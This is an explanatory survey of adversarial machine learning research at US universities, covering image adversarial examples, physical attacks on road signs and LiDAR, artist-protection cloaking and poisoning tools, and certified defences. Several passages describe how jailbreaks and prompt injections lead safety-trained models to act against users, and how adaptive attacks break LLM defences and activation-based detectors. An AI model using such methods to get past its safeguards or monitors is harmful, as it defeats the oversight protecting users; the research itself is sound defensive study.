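# Safety, interpretability and robustness research at US universities, from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton to Northeastern

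## Background: adversarial examples, safety-trained models and the groups that study them

Adversarial machine learning studies how machine learning systems fail when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. Early work covered narrow systems such as spam filters and image classifiers. The field's central concern is robustness, which is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are unusual or come from an attacker. In recent years much of the field has turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Several US university groups that began in adversarial machine learning, explainable AI or computer security now publish AI safety research. Most of the ideas these groups share come from earlier experiments on images.

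### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and returns a label such as "school bus". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term. They treated the search for such an input as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f return l:

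minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the researchers approximated it. They found a barely distinguishable adversarial example for every image they tried on every network. With AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, they altered a random set of correctly recognised photographs until the network labelled all of them "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. A classifier still recognised 51 per cent of handwritten digits under noise that made them hardly readable, but it recognised none of the adversarial digits.

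The altered images also fooled networks they were not aimed at, including networks with a different design or trained on a separate set of images. Researchers call this transfer. In the digit experiments, between 2 and 87 per cent of the altered images transferred, depending on the pair of networks.

An attacker can change a classifier's label by altering an image very slightly. A digital photograph normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical rule that lets the attacker change each value by at most 8. A value of 120 can then end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a person sees much the same picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a classifier's label with a limit of 0.007, which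 corresponds to a change of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such tiny changes suffice. The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m and the attacker may change each input by up to ε, then moving every input in its worst direction shifts the total by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, while ε stays the same for any image size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and a limit of 0.007, the worst-case shift is about 10.5. If the attacker picks each direction at random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.03.

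Deep networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. In place of the weights they used the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value raises the network's error J:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. This one-step attack made one digit classifier wrong on 89.4 per cent of the altered images. They then tried adversarial training, in which the network keeps learning from freshly made adversarial examples. The error rate fell to 17.9 per cent, although the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 per cent.

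That success was against one quick attack, and stronger attacks soon followed. More than a decade later, Rando and colleagues still described robustness to small, bounded changes as "largely unsolved". Papers on the basic phenomenon continue to appear, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs the network's parameters to compute that gradient. Researchers call this white-box access, meaning that the attacker can inspect the whole model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which sometimes include the model's numerical scores. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, has white-box access to it. Attacks can also transfer between models, so an attacker without white-box access can train a substitute model, attack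 that, and use the result against the real target.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as access to the model. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to beat. Carlini and Wagner (2017), at UC Berkeley, showed the importance of this knowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, where they re-tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images. They tested each method against up to three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew it completely, and one who knew how it had been trained but had no copy of it.

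One of the ten defences added an "adversarial" category to a digit classifier and trained the network to sort altered images into it. It caught 98.5 per cent of the altered images from an attacker unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the defended network directly, searching for images that it would put in a chosen wrong category rather than the "adversarial" one. They succeeded every time, and the average change to the image had to grow by only about 10 per cent. An attacker without a copy of the network trained a substitute on half of the data and succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

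Another detector picked up a real statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits, but the difference came from the borders of the images, which are nearly always blank in that dataset and which the attacks happened to change. The difference disappeared on colour photographs.

The detector that came closest to working ran the classifier many times with parts of the network randomly switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the altered images. They traced the failure to the function their attack was optimising, replaced it, and reached 98 per cent success. On colour images the new attack needed changes five times larger than before, but people still could not see them. An evaluator who stopped after the first attack would have reported that the defence worked.

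That risk proved general. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them adaptively. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke twelve defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of these defences, for which the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. (Carlini was by then at Anthropic.) Nasr and colleagues chose the attack to suit each defence and followed each paper's own test, so their figures do not rank the defences. A successful attack disproves a robustness claim, but a defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. The exception is a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change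 the output.

### Safety training and jailbreaks

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including text that would be unacceptable in a public product. Developers then use safety training to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The model therefore learns to refuse harmful requests after it has already learned from whatever its pretraining text contained.

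A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, because instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, lead it to act against the user's wishes. Jailbreaks are adversarial examples in a looser sense than altered photographs. An altered photograph has to look the same as the original, but a jailbreak can be any text of any length, and Rando and colleagues point out that there is no formal definition of when the output is harmful enough to count.

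Researchers therefore have to choose a scoring rule. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target behaviours, on which an attack works according to a stated judge. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, write it as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where xᵢ is one of N test prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, y is the harmful behaviour, and the judge c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Everything difficult sits inside c. Early papers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, which credits the attacker with harmless rambling. Mazeika and colleagues found that under this kind of rule the permitted length of the answer alone could move the success rate by up to 30 per cent.

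Later judges are language models or trained classifiers, and they also disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. The best, JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions, agreed with people on 92.3 per cent of one dataset, and the HarmBench classifier agreed on 88.3 per cent. In the second dataset, people had marked 73 of 330 answers as real jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that a judge giving one overall verdict, as the JailbreakBench benchmark does, counted about 85, roughly 30 of them wrongly. Because it also missed some real jailbreaks, the attack success rate it reported was only a little too high (26 per cent instead of 22). The ranking needs confirmation, because Mu's preprint is the work of one independent researcher and the team that proposed JADES also built the first dataset.

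A judge's verdict on whether an attack succeeded can depend on what text it receives with the answer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, describes one attack for which the HarmBench classifier's scores on the same saved answers differed by 71 to 87 percentage points, depending on whether it received the original harmful question or the attacker's disguised version. Comparisons between models depend less on the judge than the success rates do. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports that, across 79 models, a keyword rule and a language-model judge gave different success rates but ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. A success rate is therefore best read together with its judge, and rates from different judges are hard to compare.

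### Reading and changing activations

Jailbreak research mostly studies a model's inputs and outputs, while interpretability research studies the computation between them. Interpretability researchers work mainly with activations, the numbers a network computes at an internal layer while processing an input. A large language model produces hundreds or thousands of these numbers for each token at every layer, and a single number may not mean anything by itself. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of a layer's units were as easy to interpret as the individual units, and concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole. Much later work therefore looks for directions in that space.

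A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To test whether a layer encodes that a sentence is in French, a researcher runs French and English sentences through the model, records the activations h for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for French and near 0 for English, where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new sentences, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test this with an intervention, which changes an activation or parameter during a run to see how the output changes. For example, they might add a multiple of the "French" direction, replacing h with h + αw, and run the remaining layers. If the model switches to French, the direction has an effect. However, a large α can push the network into states that no ordinary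 text produces, so a dramatic result is not always informative.

Adaptive attacks can defeat detectors that read a model's activations. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke was a small network attached to the inner layers of an image classifier. It detected 99 per cent of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it detected 81 per cent and raised false alarms on 28 per cent of normal images. It failed completely when the attacker optimised against it directly.

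### The groups

Several of the university groups came out of computer security. Atul Prakash at the University of Michigan and Tadayoshi Kohno at the University of Washington, who has since moved to Georgetown, studied the security of everyday devices before they and their colleagues put adversarial examples on road signs. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng at the University of Chicago came from networking and systems research, and now build tools that protect artists' pictures from AI training. Prateek Mittal at Princeton has a background in privacy and network security. He and Peter Henderson, who trained in both law and computer science, study the risks of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Dawn Song's security group at UC Berkeley tests the hacking ability of AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take several steps on their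 own. Also at Berkeley, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and learning theorist Nika Haghtalab worked with Alexander Wei on why safety training fails. Wei later joined OpenAI, and Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

Other groups started in machine learning. Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon worked on optimisation and certified defences. He went on to study jailbreak suffixes, strings of text found by automated search, with Matt Fredrikson, a security researcher, and Andy Zou, then a doctoral student. The three also founded Gray Swan AI, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. His former student Eric Wong moved to the University of Pennsylvania, where he works on jailbreaks with Hamed Hassani, whose field was information theory, and George Pappas, a control engineer. At the University of Maryland, Soheil Feizi moved from information theory and statistics to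 certified defences, and Tom Goldstein moved from optimisation to watermarks for machine-written text. Bo Li at the University of Illinois, a co-author of the road-sign work and co-founder of Virtue AI, began in adversarial machine learning. Her colleague Daniel Kang worked on database systems before the evaluation of agents.

The two interpretability groups have different backgrounds from the others. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard became known for their work in data visualisation. David Bau at Northeastern started in computer vision, where he studied what individual units inside image networks respond to.

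## Altered road signs and protected artwork: Michigan, Washington and Chicago

The early attacks on image classifiers changed a digital file and fed it straight to the network. An attacker who wants to mislead a car usually cannot do that, because the car takes its own pictures and the attacker controls only the object in front of the camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) asked whether an adversarial example could still work under that restriction. Prakash and Kohno worked on it with Bo Li and Dawn Song, both then at Berkeley.

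### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker faces several problems with a road sign that do not arise with a digital photograph. The camera's distance and angle change as the car approaches, and the light varies. A camera may not pick up the tiny changes that fool a classifier on a computer. The attacker cannot alter the background, which looks different from every viewpoint, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour a computer can specify.

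Eykholt and colleagues dealt with these problems by optimising over many photographs at once. They photographed signs at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and added artificial variety by cropping the pictures and altering their brightness. They then searched for a single change δ that would make the classifier f return a chosen wrong label y* across the whole collection:

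minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

Here xᵢ is one of the photographs, and J measures how far the classifier's answer is from y*. Tᵢ moves and turns the change to match the sign's position in that photograph. The mask M confines the change to certain parts of the sign, and the researchers shaped it to look like graffiti so that people would ignore the change. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for large changes. Because the score is averaged over the photographs, a pattern that works from only one position scores badly.

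The researchers tested the method on two sign classifiers they had built. They trained one on 17 kinds of US road sign, and it classified 91 per cent of its test images correctly. They trained the other on German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German stop signs, and it scored 95.7 per cent. In the lab tests, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the wrong label that the researchers had chosen, such as "Speed Limit 45", and labelled the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. In the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame of the video.

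| Change to the sign | Classifier | Success in lab photographs | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti lettering on a stop sign | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Poster covering a right-turn sign | US signs | 73.3% | – |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

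Some of the successes were narrow. In the photograph of the black and white stickers from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the US classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The researchers also had white-box access to both classifiers and cropped each photograph by hand before classification. When they later cropped the photographs at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the stickers produced the chosen wrong label 70 per cent of the time on the US classifier and 60 per cent on the German one. The US classifier still gave some wrong label 90 per cent of the time, and the German one did so every time.

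### Classifiers and detectors

The main objection to this work concerned the cropping. A sign classifier receives a picture that is mostly sign, but a car's camera captures a whole street. The car therefore needs a detector, which finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each one and labels it. Computer vision researchers at the University of Illinois, including David Forsyth, argued that fooling a classifier showed little about fooling a detector. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, had already found that the physical attacks of the time did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They suspected that each altered sign worked only from a small range of distances.

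In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster RCNN, on the road-sign team's own pictures and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as unaltered ones. The Illinois researchers gave several reasons. Close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the attack was supposed to survive. The road-sign team's classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to change. Detectors also place their boxes inaccurately, so a pattern has to work at different positions inside the box. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had yet shown that detectors could be fooled, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

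That changed within about two months. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, produced altered images and physical objects that fooled both YOLO and Faster RCNN, although the changes had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their attack also worked on a detector, without cropping. The objection was right about the evidence available in October 2017, but detectors turned out to be vulnerable too.

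### Fake obstacles for LiDAR

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker can shine a laser at the sensor to make it record points where there is no object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) studied whether such points could make a car detect an obstacle that was not there. Most of the team was at Michigan, and they targeted Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

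They began by repeating an existing laser attack with many arrangements of fake points, including a fake wall. None was detected as an obstacle, probably because the fake points covered only about 8 degrees of the sensor's horizontal view. The researchers then measured which points they could control and searched for arrangements that Apollo's obstacle detector would accept. Ordinary optimisation succeeded only 30 per cent of the time because it kept getting stuck on poor solutions. Combining it with sampling from a wide range of positions raised the rate to around 75 per cent.

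Cao and colleagues also checked how the rest of the software would respond to a fake obstacle about 5 metres ahead. In Apollo's simulator, with recorded driving data, it made a moving car brake suddenly and kept a car waiting at a red light from moving off. They did not show this on a real road, and they assumed white-box access to the software.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presented an attack that no longer needed white-box access. It exploited the failure of the detectors of the time to account for occlusion, in which a real vehicle blocks the laser from reaching whatever is behind it. The attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on average across all the models tested. The team also proposed a defence called CARLO and a new detector design that takes the neglected physical features into account during training.

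### Tests on commercial cars

All these experiments used research models or open-source software, and few researchers had tried their attacks on cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. A much broader test came from the University of California, Irvine, where Qi Alfred Chen, a co-author of both LiDAR papers, works. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They did not name the models, under an agreement with the manufacturers.

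The researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding a real sign from a car, including one from the road-sign team. They designed the stickers using two public detectors, hoping they would also work on the cars. They drove each car towards stop signs and 25 mph signs on an empty rooftop car park and checked whether it displayed the sign to the driver. The attacks failed completely in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

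The other two combinations worked in all three runs. Both hid a stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the altered speed limit signs. One used the road-sign team's attack, which had a transfer rate of only 18.9 per cent in the original paper. A low average can therefore mask a serious weakness in one product. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer. They drove at only 5 miles per hour in bright sunshine, so the results may differ at road speeds or in worse light.

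The average was low partly because three of the four cars remembered signs. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, but a fake sign only has to register once.

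The effect on success rates can be very large. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign nine times out of ten will hide it on all ten occasions only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A fake sign that works only one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of registering at least once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time or less, even with white-box access.

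### Fawkes: protecting faces

Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng's SAND Lab at the University of Chicago applied similar mathematics to the problem of companies collecting photographs from the internet and training models on them without permission. The lab wanted to let people alter their pictures slightly before posting them, so that any model trained on the pictures would learn the wrong thing. Researchers call this data poisoning. Unlike a sticker on a stop sign, which fools an existing model, a poisoned picture affects models trained later.

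Their first well-known tool dealt with facial recognition. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, were responding to companies such as Clearview AI, which had gathered more than 3 billion online photographs to identify people. A face recognition model contains a feature extractor Φ, a network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers describing the face. Photographs of the same person should produce similar numbers. To protect a photograph x of Alice, Fawkes takes a photograph x_T of a very different person and searches for a small change δ, which the researchers call a cloak:

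minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ)) subject to |δ| < ρ

Dist is the distance between the two lists of numbers, x ⊕ δ is the cloaked photograph, and ρ limits how visible the change may be. In one example, the researchers cloaked photographs of the actress Gwyneth Paltrow using the actor Patrick Dempsey as the target. The cloaked photographs still look like Paltrow to a person, but a model trained on them learns to associate her name with the wrong features, so it identifies her as someone else when it is given a normal photograph of her.

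Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition at least 95 per cent of the time regardless of how the tracker trained its model, and every time in their tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half of the tracker's photographs were uncloaked, Fawkes still worked at least 80 per cent of the time, but only with the help of a decoy identity. The researchers acknowledged that people rarely control every picture of themselves, since friends, employers and newspapers also post them.

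Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, raised a more basic problem. A user cloaks a photograph once, but the cloak has to fool every model later trained on it. A company can keep the photographs and wait for better methods. The usual arms race between attackers and defenders does not apply, because the user cannot update a photograph that someone else has already copied. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by then, and the researchers warned that it gave users a false sense of security.

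### Glaze: disguising an artist's style

In September 2022, professional artists contacted the Chicago lab because text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions, could now imitate a particular artist's style. Someone could download about 20 of an artist's works and fine-tune an open model on them in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

Fawkes did not work well for this purpose. A face recognition model needs only the features that identify a person, but an image generator has to keep information about objects, positions, colours and much else. A cloak that tries to alter all these features uses up its small allowance of change without disguising the style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, solved this by first making a copy of the artwork in a different style. If x is a charcoal portrait, for example, Glaze might use an existing image model Ω to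 produce the same portrait as an oil painting in the style T of Van Gogh. It then searches for a cloak δ that moves the original's features towards those of the copy:

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))) subject to |δ| < p

The two pictures have nearly the same content, so the cloak mostly affects style. The limit p uses a measure of how different two pictures look to people. A model trained on the cloaked portraits should produce something closer to an oil painting when a user asks for the artist's style.

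Success is hard to measure because no formula defines an artist's style, so Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge the results. In the main study, 1,156 artists gave their views on AI art and judged the protection of cloaked works. A smaller group of 151 volunteers judged the protection under harder conditions, such as attempts to remove the cloaks. Each participant saw four original works by an artist alongside four imitations and rated how well Glaze had protected the artist's style. The researchers counted ratings of "successful" or "very successful" as successes.

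| Condition | Share of ratings that called the protection successful |
|---|---|
| No cloak | 4.6% |
| Cloak at the standard strength (p = 0.05) | 93.3% |
| Standard cloak against a commercial imitation service | over 92.1% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's works cloaked | 87.2% |
| Imitator retrains the model to ignore cloaks | over 88.7% |
| Imitator adds noise or compression, then repairs the output | over 85.3% |

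More than 92 per cent of the artists were willing to post works on their own websites with a standard cloak. Nearly a third would have accepted a cloak four times as strong, which is clearly visible. Many of them already posted low-resolution copies or added watermarks.

The artists knew they were rating a protection tool, which may have influenced them, although the 4.6 per cent rate for uncloaked works suggests that they did not simply approve of everything. More importantly, an ugly imitation also counted as a success for Glaze. That is reasonable for an artist who fears losing commissions, but it means some of the high rates reflect poor image quality rather than a disguised style. An imitator who could remove the cloak without damaging the picture would be a much greater threat.

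The Chicago team also used the paper to answer Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. Retraining a model to ignore cloaks had worked for facial recognition, but it did not defeat Glaze in the Chicago team's tests. The team explained that a face recognition model has to choose one name from a list, so it may still pick the right name when the cloak is weakened. An image generator does not choose from a list, so even a weakened cloak changes the picture it produces. Heavier retraining reduced the cloak's effect but also damaged the pictures.

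The lab released Glaze as a free application in March 2023. By June it had been downloaded more than 740,000 times, and several groups had tried to break it. The team tested the two most serious attempts, a new imitation method and repeated smoothing of the pixels, and found that Glaze still worked against both. The team also said that Glaze is limited because established artists already have many uncloaked works online and no cloak is likely to work forever.

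### Nightshade: poisoning the training data

Glaze protects the style of one artist. The lab's next tool, *Nightshade* (2023), can damage a model that trains on artists' work without permission. Nightshade images look normal to a person, but a model trained on them learns to connect particular words in a prompt with the wrong thing. The French article *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime* gives the example of a user asking for a cow flying through space and getting a handbag. The attack affects specific prompts, so a poisoned model may still answer other requests normally.

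The Chicago researchers hoped that this threat would encourage AI companies to negotiate licences for the pictures they use. The threat works only if a modest number of images can do real damage, since one artist's portfolio is tiny next to a training set of billions. Paloma McClain, an illustrator who uses Glaze, told AFP that, according to the lab's research, "it wouldn't take as many poisoned images as one might think" (TRT World, *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*). She added that enough artists would still have to use the tool. Companies would also have to be unable to find and discard the poisoned images easily.

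### The dispute over protection

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested popular protection tools that together had millions of downloads. The team, from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, included Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, who had also worked on the critique of Fawkes. They found that an imitator with no special skill could greatly weaken the protections using ordinary techniques such as upscaling, in which an image model redraws a picture at a higher resolution. From a user study, they concluded that an imitator could easily bypass every existing tool.

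Shan and colleagues had also tried an upscaler in 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion. In their test, the imitator compressed the cloaked works, trained a model on them, and upscaled the pictures it produced. The result depended on the particular attack, as it had with the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke.

Another attack, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), removes the changes directly by exploiting the regular patterns that the protection tools leave. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the researchers train a network to ignore a picture's content and reproduce only the added pattern. If the network's output contains enough information, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. On the project page, the team reports that LightShed detected Nightshade images with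 99.98 per cent accuracy and removed the protection from them. This is a serious problem for Nightshade, because a company that can detect poisoned images can discard or clean them before training.

LightShed also has a weakness, since it learns from examples of known tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that LightShed failed to remove the protection of another tool, Mist. The paper also reports that GPT-4o, a general image model that was already old by 2026, could do a better job than either LightShed or an upscaler. An imitator can use a general model without knowing which tool the artist chose. Participants judged that GPT-4o's pictures matched the intended subject better than those from the other two methods in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs.

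The Chicago team had anticipated some of this. From the start they told Glaze users, on the download page, by email and on social media, that the tool was not permanent and that future attacks might defeat it. They called it a first step that could give artists some protection until laws and regulations caught up. Critics doubt that temporary protection is worth much, because an artist cannot recall a picture once someone has copied it. The 2026 results support the critics on the technical question. Cloaks may still stop a careless imitator who trains on pictures as downloaded, but artists should not rely on them against anyone willing to clean the pictures first.

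### The tools in 2026

Glaze and Nightshade have together been downloaded close to nine million times, although this does not show how many artists still use them. Artists also have other options now. ArtStation, a large portfolio site where artists protested against AI images in 2022, was taken over by a new owner in 2026. According to Creative Bloq's *ArtStation is finally taking action against AI art*, the owner has marked all uploads as unavailable for AI training by default and is working with the internet company Cloudflare to block automated collection. The owner admits that no system can make public pictures impossible to copy.

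The legal protection that the Chicago team was waiting for has not arrived. US courts are still deciding whether training on copyrighted works counts as fair use, which would make permission unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI In The Art Market, Part 3* reports that the US Department of Justice sided with the AI companies on 1 September 2026, arguing that such training is fair use when it may advance national security. A bill in Congress, the CREATOR Act, would give artists a new right against the commercial use of AI pictures that deliberately copy their distinctive style, but only where the pictures are likely to mislead viewers or harm the market for the artist's work.

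## Defences with a mathematical guarantee: Carnegie Mellon and Maryland

By 2018, many defences against adversarial examples had failed soon after publication. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported breaking seven of the nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Some defences only disrupted the gradient that attackers normally follow, so standard attacks failed but other methods could still find adversarial examples.

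Accuracy under the known attacks is an upper bound on a classifier's true accuracy under attack, because someone may find a stronger attack. A certified defence gives a lower bound called certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the stated limit. At Carnegie Mellon, Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, argued that such proofs were necessary because a single failure could do so much harm that attackers were in effect winning.

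### Bounding every possible output

Nobody can check every altered version of an image one by one, so Wong and Kolter calculated a region that contains every output the network could produce if an attacker changed each pixel by at most ε. The exact region has a complicated shape because each unit in the network leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Wong and Kolter replaced the bent graph of this rule with a triangle that contains it, which gives a larger but simpler region. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in this larger region, no permitted change can alter the answer. They also found a quick way to bound the worst case, using one backward pass through a slightly modified network, so they could train the network to do well on the bound. Their digit classifier provably made errors on fewer than 5.8 per cent of test images when an attacker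 could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the region is larger than necessary, the method sometimes fails to certify an image that is safe. Neither this method nor its competitors worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this problem by treating the network as a black box. They started with any classifier f and an image x, and added random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They did this many times, had f label each noisy copy, and took the most common label as the answer. The vote defines a new, "smoothed" classifier g:

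g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already proposed this method and proved a guarantee for it. Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest guarantee possible. Suppose f gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability pA, and the runner-up with probability pB. Then g gives the same answer for every altered image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

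R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the straight-line distance between the two images, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. The noisy copies form a cloud around x. An attacker who alters the image moves the cloud but cannot change its shape, so the old and new clouds overlap. All we know about f is that it gives the winning label to 90 per cent of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all classifiers with that property, the one that loses votes fastest as the cloud moves divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change.

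If 90 per cent of the cloud lies on the correct side, the wall is 1.28 standard deviations from x, which is 0.64 when σ is 0.5. If the attacker moves the cloud 0.3 towards the wall, about 75 per cent of it is still on the correct side. At 0.64 the vote is tied. Any other classifier that starts with 90 per cent of the votes keeps at least as large a share after the same move, so the guarantee holds for it too. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because f might be the classifier with the flat wall.

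### What the guarantee costs

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower estimate of its probability. This leaves at most a 0.1 per cent chance that the procedure certifies too large a radius for an image. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. The largest radius the procedure can certify grows slowly with the number of copies, and is a little under 4σ even if all 100,000 receive the same label.

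The smoothed classifier needs much less computation to answer without a certificate. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per photograph but declined to answer for 12 per cent of them. An attacker can make the vote so close that the classifier keeps declining.

The ImageNet results show how much accuracy the method gives up:

| Certified radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
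|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

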